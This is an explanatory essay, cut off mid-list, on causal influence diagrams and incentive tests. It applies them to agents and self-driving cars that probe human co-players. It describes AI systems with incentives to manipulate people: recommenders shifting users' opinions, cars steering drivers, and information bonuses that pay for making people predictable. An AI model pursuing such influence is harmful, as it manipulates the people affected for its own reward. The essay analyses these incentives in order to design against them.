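A variable has positive value of control if the agent could expect a higher reward by choosing how that variable depends on its direct causes, as well as choosing its own policy. The agent may replace the rule that produces the variable with any other rule that adds no new inputs. For example, it can fix the variable at a single value, make it more accurate or make it random.

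To test for value of control, one first deletes the information links from observations that fail the value-of-information test, because an optimal policy can ignore them. The diagram admits value of control for a variable if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, still leads from it to a utility node. Without such a path, changing the variable cannot change the reward. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather or from making the forecast more accurate, but not from controlling the newspaper, because its only path to the grass runs through an observation he ignores.

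In the probe diagram, the type, the response, the disposition and the later move all pass. Setting either the type or the disposition to yielding would be worth 4 to a prober that had not issued a challenge.

Value of control can consist entirely of better information. Everitt and colleagues use an example of this in proving that their test never flags a variable without reason. The example covers the case where the path from the variable to the reward runs through the agent's own decision. In its simplest form, a hidden number S is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The reward is S multiplied by the agent's decision, so the agent earns 1 if it chooses the same number as S. Before choosing, the agent sees S multiplied by another variable, X. If X is 0, the agent always sees 0, and its expected reward is 0 whatever it chooses. If the agent can set X to 1, it sees S and earns 1 every time. Controlling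 X is therefore worth 1, although X only makes the observation informative.

The response in the probe diagram can work in the same way. Making the co-player's behaviour accurately reveal its type would be worth 2 to a prober that issues no challenge, the same as learning the type from the clairvoyant. So a positive value of control does not show that the agent would profit from changing the co-player's disposition.

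One way to tell the two kinds of gain apart is to ask what the agent would gain by forcing the variable to a single value, which Shachter and Heckerman call the *value of Do*. Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that this is zero for the step counter, which only provides information. A prober would likewise gain nothing by forcing every co-player to give way without changing their dispositions, because the response would no longer distinguish between types. Forcing the disposition itself to be yielding, by contrast, is worth the full 4. This test works when a variable only informs the agent or only affects the reward by another route. If a variable does both, its value of Do can be positive even though part of its value comes from information.

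### What the prober can use its probe to influence

A variable, such as the weather, can have value of control even if the agent cannot affect it. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. The definition splits the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing only the first copy would change the agent's expected reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

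Let U be the reward and X_d the value X would have taken under decision d. Then U_{X_d} is the reward when X takes that value and everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U_{X_d} given what the agent has seen differs from that of U for some d. Judea Pearl calls such a difference a natural indirect effect.

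The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. Both halves of the path are necessary, because changing the copy of the decision that acts through X cannot change the reward if the decision does not affect X or X does not affect the reward. To prove that a complete path is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues let each variable along it take the value of the one before, so that the agent earns 1 by choosing 1 but would earn 0 if the copy acting through X were 0.

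The test can be applied, for example, to a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's original opinions, because it cannot affect them. It may have one on the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts, because those opinions affect what the user clicks.

For the probe, with the policy for the later move held fixed, the three tests give the following results.

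| Variable | Value of information for the probe | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Disposition | Not defined, as it comes after the probe | Possible | Possible |
| Response | Not defined, as it comes after the probe | Possible | Possible |

No arrow leads from the probe to the type, so the prober can want to know the type but cannot use the probe to control it. The prober steers through the path probe → disposition → reward and learns through the path probe → response → later move → reward. Both are directed paths, and the test does not distinguish them.

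Whether an incentive is actually present depends on the numbers and on the fixed policy. The next table gives the expected payoff from the original challenge, which turns a firm co-player into a yielding one with probability 0.8. It also gives the expected payoff when only the disposition, or only the response, is set to what it would have been without a challenge. All these payoffs exclude the cost of 1. Under all three policies, the prober's best first move is to issue the challenge.

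| Fixed policy for the later move | Actual challenge | Disposition as if unchallenged | Response as if unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press only if the co-player gives way | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Always press | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Press after any challenge, otherwise share | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Under the first policy, the prober has a control incentive on the response but not on the disposition. It shares with every co-player that was firm before the challenge, so it gains nothing when the challenge changes a firm co-player's disposition. The challenge still does this to four out of five of them, as a side effect. The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy causes, so a prober can change the disposition without having a control incentive on it.

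The second policy reverses the incentives, because the prober ignores the response and benefits only from turning firm co-players. The third policy produces both incentives, but the response carries no useful information about the co-player's type. The prober presses whether or not the co-player gave way, so the response shows only that a challenge took place. An instrumental control incentive on the response can therefore exist even when the prober uses nothing it learns about the co-player.

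### Why a ban on influence would also ban learning

A designer who tried to protect co-players by forbidding any incentive to influence their behaviour would also prevent a prober from benefiting from what its probe reveals, because a response to a probe is behaviour. To remove every possible control incentive on the response, the designer would have to cut one of the three arrows in the path probe → response → later move → reward. Without the first arrow, the probe no longer provokes a response. Without the second, the prober ignores the response, and without the third, the later move doesn't affect its reward.

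The designer could narrow the ban to the disposition. The path probe → disposition → reward has two arrows. The designer usually cannot change the first, which is a fact about the co-player, but the second is easier to change because the designer chooses the reward. However, if the reward no longer depends on the disposition, the type is connected to the reward only through the prober's own later move. The type then fails the value-of-information test for that move, so the prober has no reason to learn it.

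In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system designed to deal with forecasts that come true because people believe them. A coin toss decides whether people read each answer. If they do, the system's reward is zero whatever happens. If nobody does, the system is rewarded for accuracy. It can therefore earn a reward only when its answer cannot affect the world. This works because a forecast can be checked for accuracy even if nobody reads it. The same design would not work for a prober, because a probe has to be sent to produce a response, so the prober must be able to affect the co-player in the rounds that are rewarded.

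A designer could instead keep the type connected to the reward and disconnect the changed disposition. Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar for the recommender, which would be rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would make. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it would still have a reason to choose posts that suit her. The model's predictions must exclude any effect that earlier posts had on her. Path-specific objectives generalise this approach by rewarding only the effects that travel along chosen paths.

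Under the 2019 paper's distinction, a variable offers direct control if its path to the reward avoids the agent's decision, and improves information if the path runs through that decision. If the prober's later move is treated as the decision, the disposition offers direct control and the response offers information. A designer needs this distinction, but fixing the later policy hides it because the later move then looks like any other chance node.

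The division holds only if the response does not change the disposition. A person who gives way once in front of others may find it easier to give way again. In that case, the diagram needs an arrow from response to disposition, which creates the path probe → response → disposition → reward. The response now offers both information about the disposition and direct control over it, so rewarding the prober for a particular response would partly reward the prober for steering the disposition.

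### What a diagram cannot show

The tests give only yes-or-no answers, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. A probe that makes a co-player slightly more yielding for a minute has the same diagram as one that does so for life. A positive result also means only that the incentive may exist. In two cases in the table of fixed policies, an incentive is possible according to the diagram but absent according to the numbers.

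Such cases may be rare. The 2019 paper cites a theorem by Christopher Meek that variables a diagram allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and suggests that a similar result probably holds for incentives. But a result about almost all distributions offers limited reassurance about optimised policies, such as pressing only when the co-player gives way, which is the best policy for weaker challenges. A negative result is firmer because, if the diagram is right, a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

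Drawing the diagram requires knowing the causal structure, and data on what the prober did and what followed may not be enough to establish it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a decision affects X and X affects the reward. A second diagram replaces the arrow from X to the reward with one from the decision to the reward. Both diagrams can give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the correct one shows a control incentive on X. An analyst who drew the prober's reward as depending directly on the probe, and not on the disposition, could predict every payoff correctly and still miss the incentive to steer the disposition. Designers often know the parts of the structure they chose, such as which measurements enter the reward, but they seldom choose how a probe affects a person.

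A prober may wrongly assume that its challenges don't change anyone. It will then plan as if the arrow from probe to disposition did not exist, so it won't challenge people in order to change their dispositions, even if the true diagram shows that it would benefit. It may still change them by accident. The 2019 paper suggests representing each agent's beliefs with an extension called networks of influence diagrams.

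Diagrams are also awkward when an action changes which events can happen. For example, an insulted seller may walk out, leaving no later move to make. A tree with a separate branch for her departure shows this more naturally, although trees grow much faster than diagrams as the number of variables rises.

### Several decisions and several agents

Holding the later policy fixed can hide a control incentive that the prober would have if it could choose both decisions. Suppose an analyst fixes the policy of pressing only when the co-player gives way. At a 0.8 chance of turning a firm co-player, the analyst finds no control incentive on the disposition. But this policy gives the prober a net payoff of 7, while pressing after every challenge would give it 8, and under that policy it would benefit from every firm co-player it turned. At a 0.4 chance, pressing only when the co-player gives way is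 the best policy, and the prober has no control incentive on the disposition even if it can choose both decisions.

Another option is to treat the whole plan, both the probe and the later move, as one decision, so that the two can adapt to each other. Everitt and colleagues note in their post that this works only with a single agent and no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. That is a serious loss for a designer who objects to what the probe does but not to what the later move does.

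van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended the value-of-information test to several decisions. The difficulty is that a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward if its final decision matches a random bit. An earlier decision could observe the bit and pass it on, but if the final decision can match the bit without this help, the earlier observation is worthless. Their proof constructs models in which each decision has to pass on what it sees, so that no other decision can make up for a missing observation. The test itself, which Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000, removes useless information links one at a time until none are left. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that any remaining link from a chance node can be valuable.

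The theorem requires the diagram to be *soluble*, which means that the agent can work out its best later policy without knowing which policy it followed earlier. The probe diagram is not soluble as drawn, because the right way to interpret a co-player's response depends on how hard the prober pushed, and the later move has no link from the probe. If the prober remembers its probe, the diagram gains that link and becomes soluble. The test then confirms that the response can have value of information for the later move when the prober is free to choose both decisions. It does not cover the value of remembering the probe itself. The theorem excludes links from earlier decisions because an agent sometimes has no need to remember a decision it could have predicted from its own plan.

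Van Merwijk and colleagues also applied the test to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a human, and confirmed that the suggestions can be worth observing because they reveal what the human wants. They assumed the human had already settled on a policy. They left value of control, instrumental control incentives and diagrams with several agents to future work, so their theorem extends only the analysis of what a prober wants to learn.

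Modelling a co-player that chooses its own policy requires a diagram with more than one agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops *causal games*, in which every agent has its own decision and utility nodes. The paper also adds a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows showing which other rules and facts about the game it depends on. These nodes make it possible to distinguish an intervention made after the agents have settled on their policies from one they know about beforehand and can adapt to.

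The main example resembles a probe for a hidden type. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university, and a firm sees that decision before deciding whether to offer a job. Secretly sending a worker to university doesn't change the firm's hiring policy, so the firm may misjudge her. If a lottery openly decides who goes, the firm sees the same degree but knows that it is no longer evidence of temperament. In this example, the firm's best policy is then to offer everyone a job.

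A larger example shows how wrong a fixed-policy analysis can be. Hammond and colleagues modelled the British home insurance market, where firms charged new customers less than existing ones and so profited from people who never switched. The financial regulator proposed banning the practice and expected customers to benefit. In the model, the firms responded by raising their prices for new customers, and the average customer's benefit fell from £52 to about £23. An analysis that held the firms' pricing to new customers fixed would have missed this response. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, and they found that customers did gain if the ban came with free switching.

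Games also often have several equilibria, so an agent may have a control incentive in one but not in another. As a direction for research, Hammond and colleagues propose asking whether there is any rational outcome in which a given agent has a given incentive. They note that earlier work on incentives covered only one agent and one decision.

More recent papers also connect causal models with games. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) moves from ordinary causal graphs to influence diagrams and then to causal games. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game from a causal model, where every move is an intervention on a variable that some agent controls. This lets them trace the effects of each agent's strategic choices. They say there has been little research on causality in such settings.

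For now, the working group advises using the single-decision tests when nothing else adapts to the change. Its post gives a machine learning example in which this condition fails. One program, the actor, chooses actions, and its only reward is the scores it receives from another program, the critic. No path leads from the state of the world to those scores, so the tests show no incentive to control the state. But the critic learns to predict which actions lead to real rewards, so the actor ends up acting as though it wanted to control the state. A prober rewarded by a learned score could start to steer co-players in the same way if the score came to reflect the profits from steering.

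## A self-driving car that tests a human driver

A self-driving car that has to change lanes needs to predict whether the driver alongside will make room, and it can test this by drifting slightly towards her. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a simulated car to devise such tests itself. They added a bonus to the car's objective for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, which makes their design a form of explicit dual control. The design assumes that testing a driver does not change her. If a designer drops that assumption and has the car track changes in the driver, the same bonus rewards the car for making her predictable.

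### A reward for certainty

The driver has an internal state, φ, that the car cannot observe, such as whether she is attentive or distracted. The car holds a belief b, which gives each possible state a probability, and the entropy of the belief measures how uncertain the car is:

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy comes out in bits. Two equally likely states give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. At each time step the car's reward is

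H(before) − H(after) + λ × task reward

where the first two terms are the entropy of the belief before and after the car sees how the driver reacts. Here λ multiplies the task reward, whereas Palafox and colleagues attached it to the information term, so a larger λ makes this car probe less. Over several steps the falls in entropy add up to the difference between the first belief and the last. The car cannot alter its first belief, so apart from the task reward it looks for the plan that leaves the least expected uncertainty at the end.

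Sadigh and colleagues kept the task reward mainly so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it tested a driver. They chose λ by experiment. The full dual control problem is too hard to solve exactly for realistic driving, and most earlier planners had approximated it by observing passively and acting on the current estimate. Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that their method estimates the driver's state better, not that it solves the full problem better.

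### How the car plans a probe

The car needs a model of how each kind of driver would respond. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver maximises her own reward, which depends on features such as staying in her lane, keeping up her speed and keeping clear of other cars. They estimated the weights of these features from driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function that best explains recorded behaviour. To model a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. They assumed this difference between the two kinds of driver rather than estimating it from people who were actually distracted.

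To evaluate a possible plan, the car works out what an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each do if they knew the plan in advance. It then calculates how much each response would shift its belief, assuming that a driver is exponentially less likely to choose actions that give her less reward. Finally, it averages the remaining uncertainty across the two kinds of driver, weighting each by its current probability.

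Some invented numbers show why this favours probing. Suppose the car considers the driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before, so its belief hardly changes. Suppose that if it nudges towards her, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The probability that she is attentive then rises to 0.82 if she slows down and falls to 0.11 if she does not. The expected entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.60, so the nudge yields an expected 0.40 bits of information.

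The car improves its plan by gradient ascent, making small changes that raise the expected reward, and it replans at every time step. Its movements affect its uncertainty through the driver's response, so it has to calculate how her best response shifts when its plan changes. At her best response, a small change in her actions makes no difference to her reward. Requiring this to stay true as the car's plan changes gives a formula for the shift. The car uses this formula to learn about the driver, but with a different objective it could use the same formula to control her.

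### Three probes and eight drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tried the method in three situations. The table's last column describes how the probing car behaved towards distracted people in the study that followed.

| Probe | Expected from an attentive driver | Expected from a distracted driver | What the car did with distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges into her lane on a highway | Slows down or speeds up to avoid the car | Keeps her speed and gets closer | Moved back to its own lane |
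| Brakes in front of her on a highway | Slows down | Struggles to keep a safe distance | Braked less |
| Inches into an intersection | Slows down | Does not slow down | Stopped, and even backed up |

They compared this car with a passive one, which tried only to avoid collisions and updated its belief about the driver from what it happened to observe. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, the probing car's belief was more accurate in every situation. The passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse.

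They then recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, each with at least two years' experience, to drive in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every participant encountered both cars while attentive and while distracted, in a balanced order. They watched the road and avoided collisions in the attentive condition, and played a game on a mobile phone in the distracted one. During each drive, the researchers recorded the probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive.

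That probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones (F = 3080.3 in an analysis of variance, which compares differences between conditions with the variation within them). The interaction between the kind of car and the driver's state (F = 1444.8) matters more for the value of probing. The probing car gave attentive drivers a higher probability of attention than the passive car did, and gave distracted drivers a lower one. All four combinations of car and driver state differed from each other (p < 0.0001).

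The number of people alone can't explain such large statistics. The analysis included time as a covariate, so it presumably treated many moments of each drive as separate observations. Those observations are far from independent, because the car computes each belief from the one before. A test that counted each driver once, recording only which car did better, could not give a p-value below about 0.008 even if all eight results pointed the same way. That would still be good evidence that probing helps with drivers like these in a simulator, but it would reveal little about how much the benefit varies between people. The sample also had no older drivers.

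A sample of eight is also too small to rule out uncommon reactions. If one driver in ten turned aggressive when tested by a car, a random sample of eight would include no such driver 43 per cent of the time. The study was not designed to detect such a change, since it measured the car's estimate of the drivers' attention and not how the probes affected them afterwards.

A probe can also easily change a driver's attention. A driver playing a game on her phone may look up when the car in front brakes and stay attentive from then on. In a model with a fixed φ, her caution is evidence that she was attentive all along. The car's belief would count as wrong in the study because she was in the distracted condition, even though it would be right about her state at that moment.

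Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver keeps her style and preferences throughout the interaction, but they acknowledged as a limitation that these might change over time or through the robot's influence. Their example was that "a defensive driver becomes more aggressive when the robot probes her". They also had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and they expected that some might react badly.

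### The same driver model used for steering

The same four researchers published *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* in the same year. Its abstract describes actions that "purposefully change human state". The car merges in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocks two lanes to move her into a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that she goes first. These manoeuvres emerged, without being individually programmed, when the car planned with a model of a driver who maximises her own reward. User tests suggested that the car could cause the changes it planned.

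The driver model in the probing paper comes from this companion work, with a hidden variable φ added. Both cars therefore predict human responses in the same way, but they use the predictions differently. The probing car looks for movements that will draw different responses from different drivers, while the companion paper's car looks for movements that will draw a useful response. A nudge towards the next lane can serve both purposes if attentive drivers brake and distracted ones do not, because the braking identifies the attentive drivers and also opens a gap.

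The "human state" in the companion paper is mainly the position and speed of the driver's car. That paper's planner steers her response on this occasion without changing her disposition, because her reward function stays the same. The probing car's task reward also depends on her response. If that reward includes getting into the next lane, the car benefits when she brakes, even if it learns nothing from her braking. The objective in the probing paper can therefore reward some steering even when φ is fixed.

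In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined both lines of work in one framework. They treated the driver as part of a system that the car controls indirectly, and her actions as observations of her hidden preferences. They analysed how active estimation affected the car's actual reward, which the 2016 paper had left open, and reported that it improved efficiency. In a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh presented the programme as a way for autonomous cars to influence people towards safer and more efficient driving. Her first example is a car that nudges into a lane to slow the cars there, the same manoeuvre that the probing paper used to test the driver.

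### What the bonus pays for when the driver can change

If φ is fixed, uncertainty about the driver can fall on average only if the car observes something. If φ can change, a designer may have the belief track the driver's current state, since the car has to respond to that state next. The belief can then become more certain because the driver has changed, even if the car has learned nothing about her.

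The following calculation is new and uses the firm-or-yielding example. At the start the co-player is equally likely to be firm or yielding, so the prober's uncertainty is 1 bit. The challenge turns a firm co-player into a yielding one with probability 0.8. A prober that issues it and then looks away knows that the co-player is now yielding with probability 0.9. The entropy of that belief is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

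The bonus is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, although the prober has observed nothing and so learned nothing about what the co-player was like. A harmless question that both kinds of co-player answer truthfully nine times out of ten would receive the same bonus, because the answer leaves the prober with a belief of 0.9 in one state or the other.

If the prober does watch the reaction, it learns which type the co-player was before the probe. A co-player that was yielding still is, so no uncertainty remains. One that was firm is now yielding with probability 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.36 bits, so the total bonus is 0.64, of which only 0.11 comes from watching.

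The payment splits into these two parts for any probe. Write D for the disposition before the probe, D′ for the disposition after it and R for the response, with H(D′ | R) as the expected uncertainty about D′ once the prober has seen R:

H(D) − H(D′ | R) = [H(D) − H(D′)] + [H(D′) − H(D′ | R)]

The first bracket is what the prober earns without observing the response. The second is the value of what it learns from the response about the co-player's current disposition. The table gives the results for different probabilities that the probe changes a firm co-player's disposition, assuming the response always reveals the co-player's type.

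| Chance of turning a firm co-player | Bonus without watching | Bonus with watching | Information about the original type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prober gets the full one-bit bonus whether its challenge changes nobody or changes every firm co-player. In the first case the whole bonus comes from learning, and in the second the prober could have gotten it without watching. The bonus is also the same at 0.2 as at 0.8, so a designer who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it came from steering.

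The bonus can also change what the prober does. Suppose the designer values each bit at 2 units of payoff. Issuing the challenge lowers the prober's payoff by 1, but the bonus for issuing it without seeing the reaction is 1.06. The prober would therefore challenge co-players even if it could never see a reaction and had no later move.

The first bracket can also be negative. Suppose a car is 90 per cent sure that a driver is defensive, and its probe would make enough defensive drivers aggressive that the two styles became equally likely. The car's uncertainty would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so this bracket would lower the bonus by 0.53 bits. Here the flaw happens to protect the driver, but the bonus favours whatever makes people easier to predict, and a frightened driver may be as predictable as a calm one.

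The 2016 design as written does not have this flaw. It treats φ as fixed, and its planner does not predict that a probe will change the driver, so it can't plan to collect the extra reward. The flaw appears when somebody removes the limitation that Sadigh and colleagues identified, by adding a rule for how probes change drivers, but leaves the bonus unchanged.

### Scoring the driver as she was before the probe

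The bonus can instead reward a fall in uncertainty about the type as it was before the probe:

H(type) − H(type | R)

A prober that doesn't watch the co-player after the challenge still considers it equally likely that the co-player was firm or yielding beforehand, so it scores zero. If it watches, it scores 1 bit, however many firm co-players the challenge makes yielding. The prober is no longer rewarded for steering alone, because nothing it does can change what the co-player was like before the challenge.

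A simpler change would be to keep the belief about the present disposition and reward only the second bracket in the earlier formula. That also removes the reward for a blind challenge, but it can reward the prober for disturbing a co-player it already understands. Suppose the prober knows that a co-player is yielding and has a probe that makes it firm half the time, with a response that reveals the result. The probe creates 1 bit of uncertainty about the new disposition and the response resolves it, so the prober earns 1 bit. It would earn nothing if the probe were scored on the co-player's original type.

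The repaired bonus does not change the task reward. In the example, the prober would issue the challenge even without a bonus, because changing the driver's disposition increases the prober's task reward. Removing that incentive requires changing what the task reward counts, for instance by using an objective that holds the disposition fixed.

The repair also gives the prober no reason to be gentle, because the bonus ignores any changes the probe causes in the co-player. Two probes that reveal the type equally well earn the same bonus, even if one changes four in five firm co-players and the other changes none. If the harsher probe gives up slightly less reward, the prober will choose it.

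The repaired bonus still rewards some steering, because a probe can change people in ways that make their original type easier to read. Suppose a co-player left alone behaves according to its type six times in ten. One observation then reveals 0.03 bits about the type. Now suppose a frightening probe makes firm co-players more stubborn and yielding ones more timid, so that each behaves according to its type nine times in ten. One observation then reveals 0.53 bits. The prober has learned more about the original type, but it did so by making the two types behave more differently. Removing this reward requires calculating the co-player's response as if the probe had not changed its disposition.

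The score also depends on the prober having the right model of what its probes do. Suppose the prober misses the reaction to the challenge but later sees exactly how the co-player behaves, and wrongly assumes that types and dispositions are the same. It sees nine in ten co-players yield and concludes that they were always yielding, just as a car might mistake a startled driver for one who was attentive all along. It counts a full bit of information gained about each co-player, but it is wrong about four in ten of all co-players. A prober that understood the challenge would have gained only 0.11 bits about the type from the same observations.

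A designer must also decide what "before the probe" means when there are many probes. Sadigh and colleagues recompute their reward at each step. If the repaired bonus did the same, with each step scored on the driver's state just before it, the car could unsettle her in one step and receive a bonus in the next for learning how she reacted. Fixing the reference point at the first contact prevents this, but the car then receives no bonus for noticing changes it did not cause, such as a driver becoming tired on a long journey.

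### Planning without an information bonus

In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) replaced the bonus with implicit dual control, which values information only for its usefulness. A bonus needs a weight, and they argued that choosing one is difficult and can make performance inconsistent.

The planner builds a tree of possible futures. Each branch is a sample of the driver's hidden state and of random disturbances, and the car updates its belief about the driver along every branch. That belief depends on how the car would have moved, so the planner can compare a movement that would reveal the driver's intentions early with one that would not. The number of branches grows exponentially with each step, so the tree stops branching after a few steps and the car plans the rest as if it would learn nothing more.

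In the first driving example, the hidden state covers how distracted or focused the driver is and whether she prefers the left or right lane. She makes room for the car only if she is focused. In the second, the two cars meet at an intersection without traffic lights, and the driver may be more or less cooperative. She may also expect the best or the worst from the car, or ignore it.

Hu and Fisac compared the implicit planner with four others:

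| Planner | How it treats uncertainty about the driver |
|---|---|
| Explicit dual control | Adds the information bonus of Sadigh and colleagues, with a tuned weight |
| Non-dual scenario tree | Considers several possible drivers but does not expect its actions to teach it anything |
| Certainty equivalent | Plans as if its current estimate were correct |
| Strategy alignment | Infers which equilibrium of a game the driver is playing and adopts the matching strategy |

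The experiments varied each planner's settings, such as its acceleration limits and the penalty for coming close to other cars, and ran 100 simulated trials for each combination. The trials differed in starting positions, random disturbances and how the driver's hidden state changed. In both driving examples, the implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even with its least cautious settings. In the lane example, the information-bonus planner also kept collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher. The two planners that could probe balanced driving cost and safety better than the three that could not.

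A collision rate approaching 15 per cent would be far too high on a real road, so the result is useful only for comparing planners on deliberately difficult problems. With 100 trials, a measured rate of 10 per cent is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. A game-theoretic program simulated the drivers, and the planner used the same kind of program to predict them, so they were easier to predict than people.

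Individual trials suggest where the differences came from. In one, the driver's lane preference switched from right to left after six seconds. The implicit planner had approached along the centre of the road, which tested her preference and left room to escape on either side. It avoided her with a sharp right turn. The bonus planner had reduced its uncertainty well at the beginning but missed the more efficient route past her on the right. All the planners that could not probe hit her. In another trial, the strategy-alignment planner stayed behind a driver for the full ten seconds because it never learned that she was willing to make room, while the implicit planner overtook her in six.

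The lower cost did not require more computing time. With one human driver, the implicit planner took an average of 0.478 seconds to choose each action, and the bonus planner took 0.481. Actions were 0.2 seconds apart, so neither implementation could have run in real time. With three people in the scene, the average rose to about four seconds.

Removing the bonus also removes the 0.53 bits it would have awarded for a blind challenge. But Hu and Fisac measured success by the car's own driving cost, and an implicit planner values anything that lowers that cost. In the firm-or-yielding example, it would challenge co-players just to change them. The results are good evidence that a car drives better if it values information by its use, but they don't bear on whether it can use information without also benefiting from steering other drivers' behavior.

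In Hu and Fisac's experiments, the car also could not influence the hidden state. A driver's lane preference could switch, but the switching rule did not depend on the car's actions. They mentioned that later methods might handle "the effect of robot decisions on the human's hidden state". A planner that included this effect would also steer the hidden state, as a controller in Feldbaum's framework does when the unknown parameters depend on its input.

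### Drivers who change over many encounters

Later researchers have modelled this influence, usually to make use of it. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) represents a person by internal parameters that change as she learns. Someone operating a robot remotely might be learning how heavily it moves, or might steer it towards one goal at first and then settle on an easier one. The robot infers a model of how these parameters change and uses it to influence what the person comes to believe or prefer.

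Earlier methods for influencing people assumed that a person always responds to the same robot behaviour in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence in user studies that these methods worked in the first few encounters, but that people then adapted. If an autonomous car had repeatedly cut off a driver, for example, the driver might accelerate to stop it merging again. Sagheb and colleagues also warned that repeated merging may make drivers more aggressive, which is close to the reaction Sadigh and colleagues had feared from probing.

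Their framework treats the person's strategy, and how it shifts in response to the robot, as hidden states that the robot has to estimate. They showed that earlier methods, including the 2016 work on planning to affect drivers, are simplified versions of this framework. They tested it with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car beside an autonomous one. Over more than 25 repeated interactions, their approach kept its influence better than the earlier methods did. These samples are again small, but repeating the encounters let the researchers observe adaptation, which they would have missed in a single drive.

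Sagheb and colleagues define influence as changing a person's strategy in a way that increases the robot's long-term reward. A probe that happened to make drivers angrier and reduced the car's reward would not count. This is the same distinction as the one between a control incentive and a side effect. But their robot plans the changes that benefit it, unlike a robot designed to leave people as they are.

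Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, modelled the driver's belief about the car as a number from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). This belief changes slowly over many encounters. It shapes her strategy, the weight she puts on making progress compared with staying safe, which changes faster. A driver who has learned that the car always gives way will refuse to let it in, so the car does worse and worse. Earlier long-term methods prevented this by making the car unpredictable, which made it hard for people to trust.

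The car's planner includes the following cost whenever the two vehicles are close enough to be negotiating over the road:

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost is high when the driver thinks she can exploit the car, and the trust cost is high when the car behaves erratically. Only the influence cost counts at β = 1, and only the trust cost counts at β = 0. In simulations, a study with human participants and trials with real vehicles, Mun and colleagues found that the car merged about as well as cars that relied on unpredictability, and that people trusted it significantly more. In one demonstration with real vehicles, the human driver consistently yielded across ten merges.

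The trust term limits how the car may influence people but does not remove the reward for influencing them. Mun and colleagues measure trust by how transparent the car's behaviour is, so a car that pushed in every time, smoothly and predictably, could satisfy the trust term while teaching everyone to give way.

Their car also updates its estimate of the driver's belief partly from its own conduct. Besides her actions, it uses the gap between the vehicles and how fast that gap is closing, on the assumption that if it merges aggressively, she will conclude that it does not intend to yield. This is sensible modelling, and the planner gets no reward for becoming more certain. But if a designer added the 2016 information bonus, the car could get part of that bonus by merging aggressively and inferring what the driver must now think of it, much as the prober in the firm-or-yielding example is credited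 with 0.53 bits without watching.

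## Testing a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round. A one-line rule can specify everything a co-player will do, so researchers can calculate exactly what a probe is worth against each rule. With drivers, by contrast, they have to estimate how people react to being tested, and small samples can mislead them.

In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The table gives the prober's payoffs, and the co-player's are symmetric.

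| Prober's move | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In any round, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. But two players who both defect get only 1 each, while two who both cooperate get 3 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff one round away is worth 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away is worth 0.81 times as much, and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

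Suppose the co-player follows one of three rules:

- The *unconditional cooperator* cooperates in every round.
- *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the prober's previous move.
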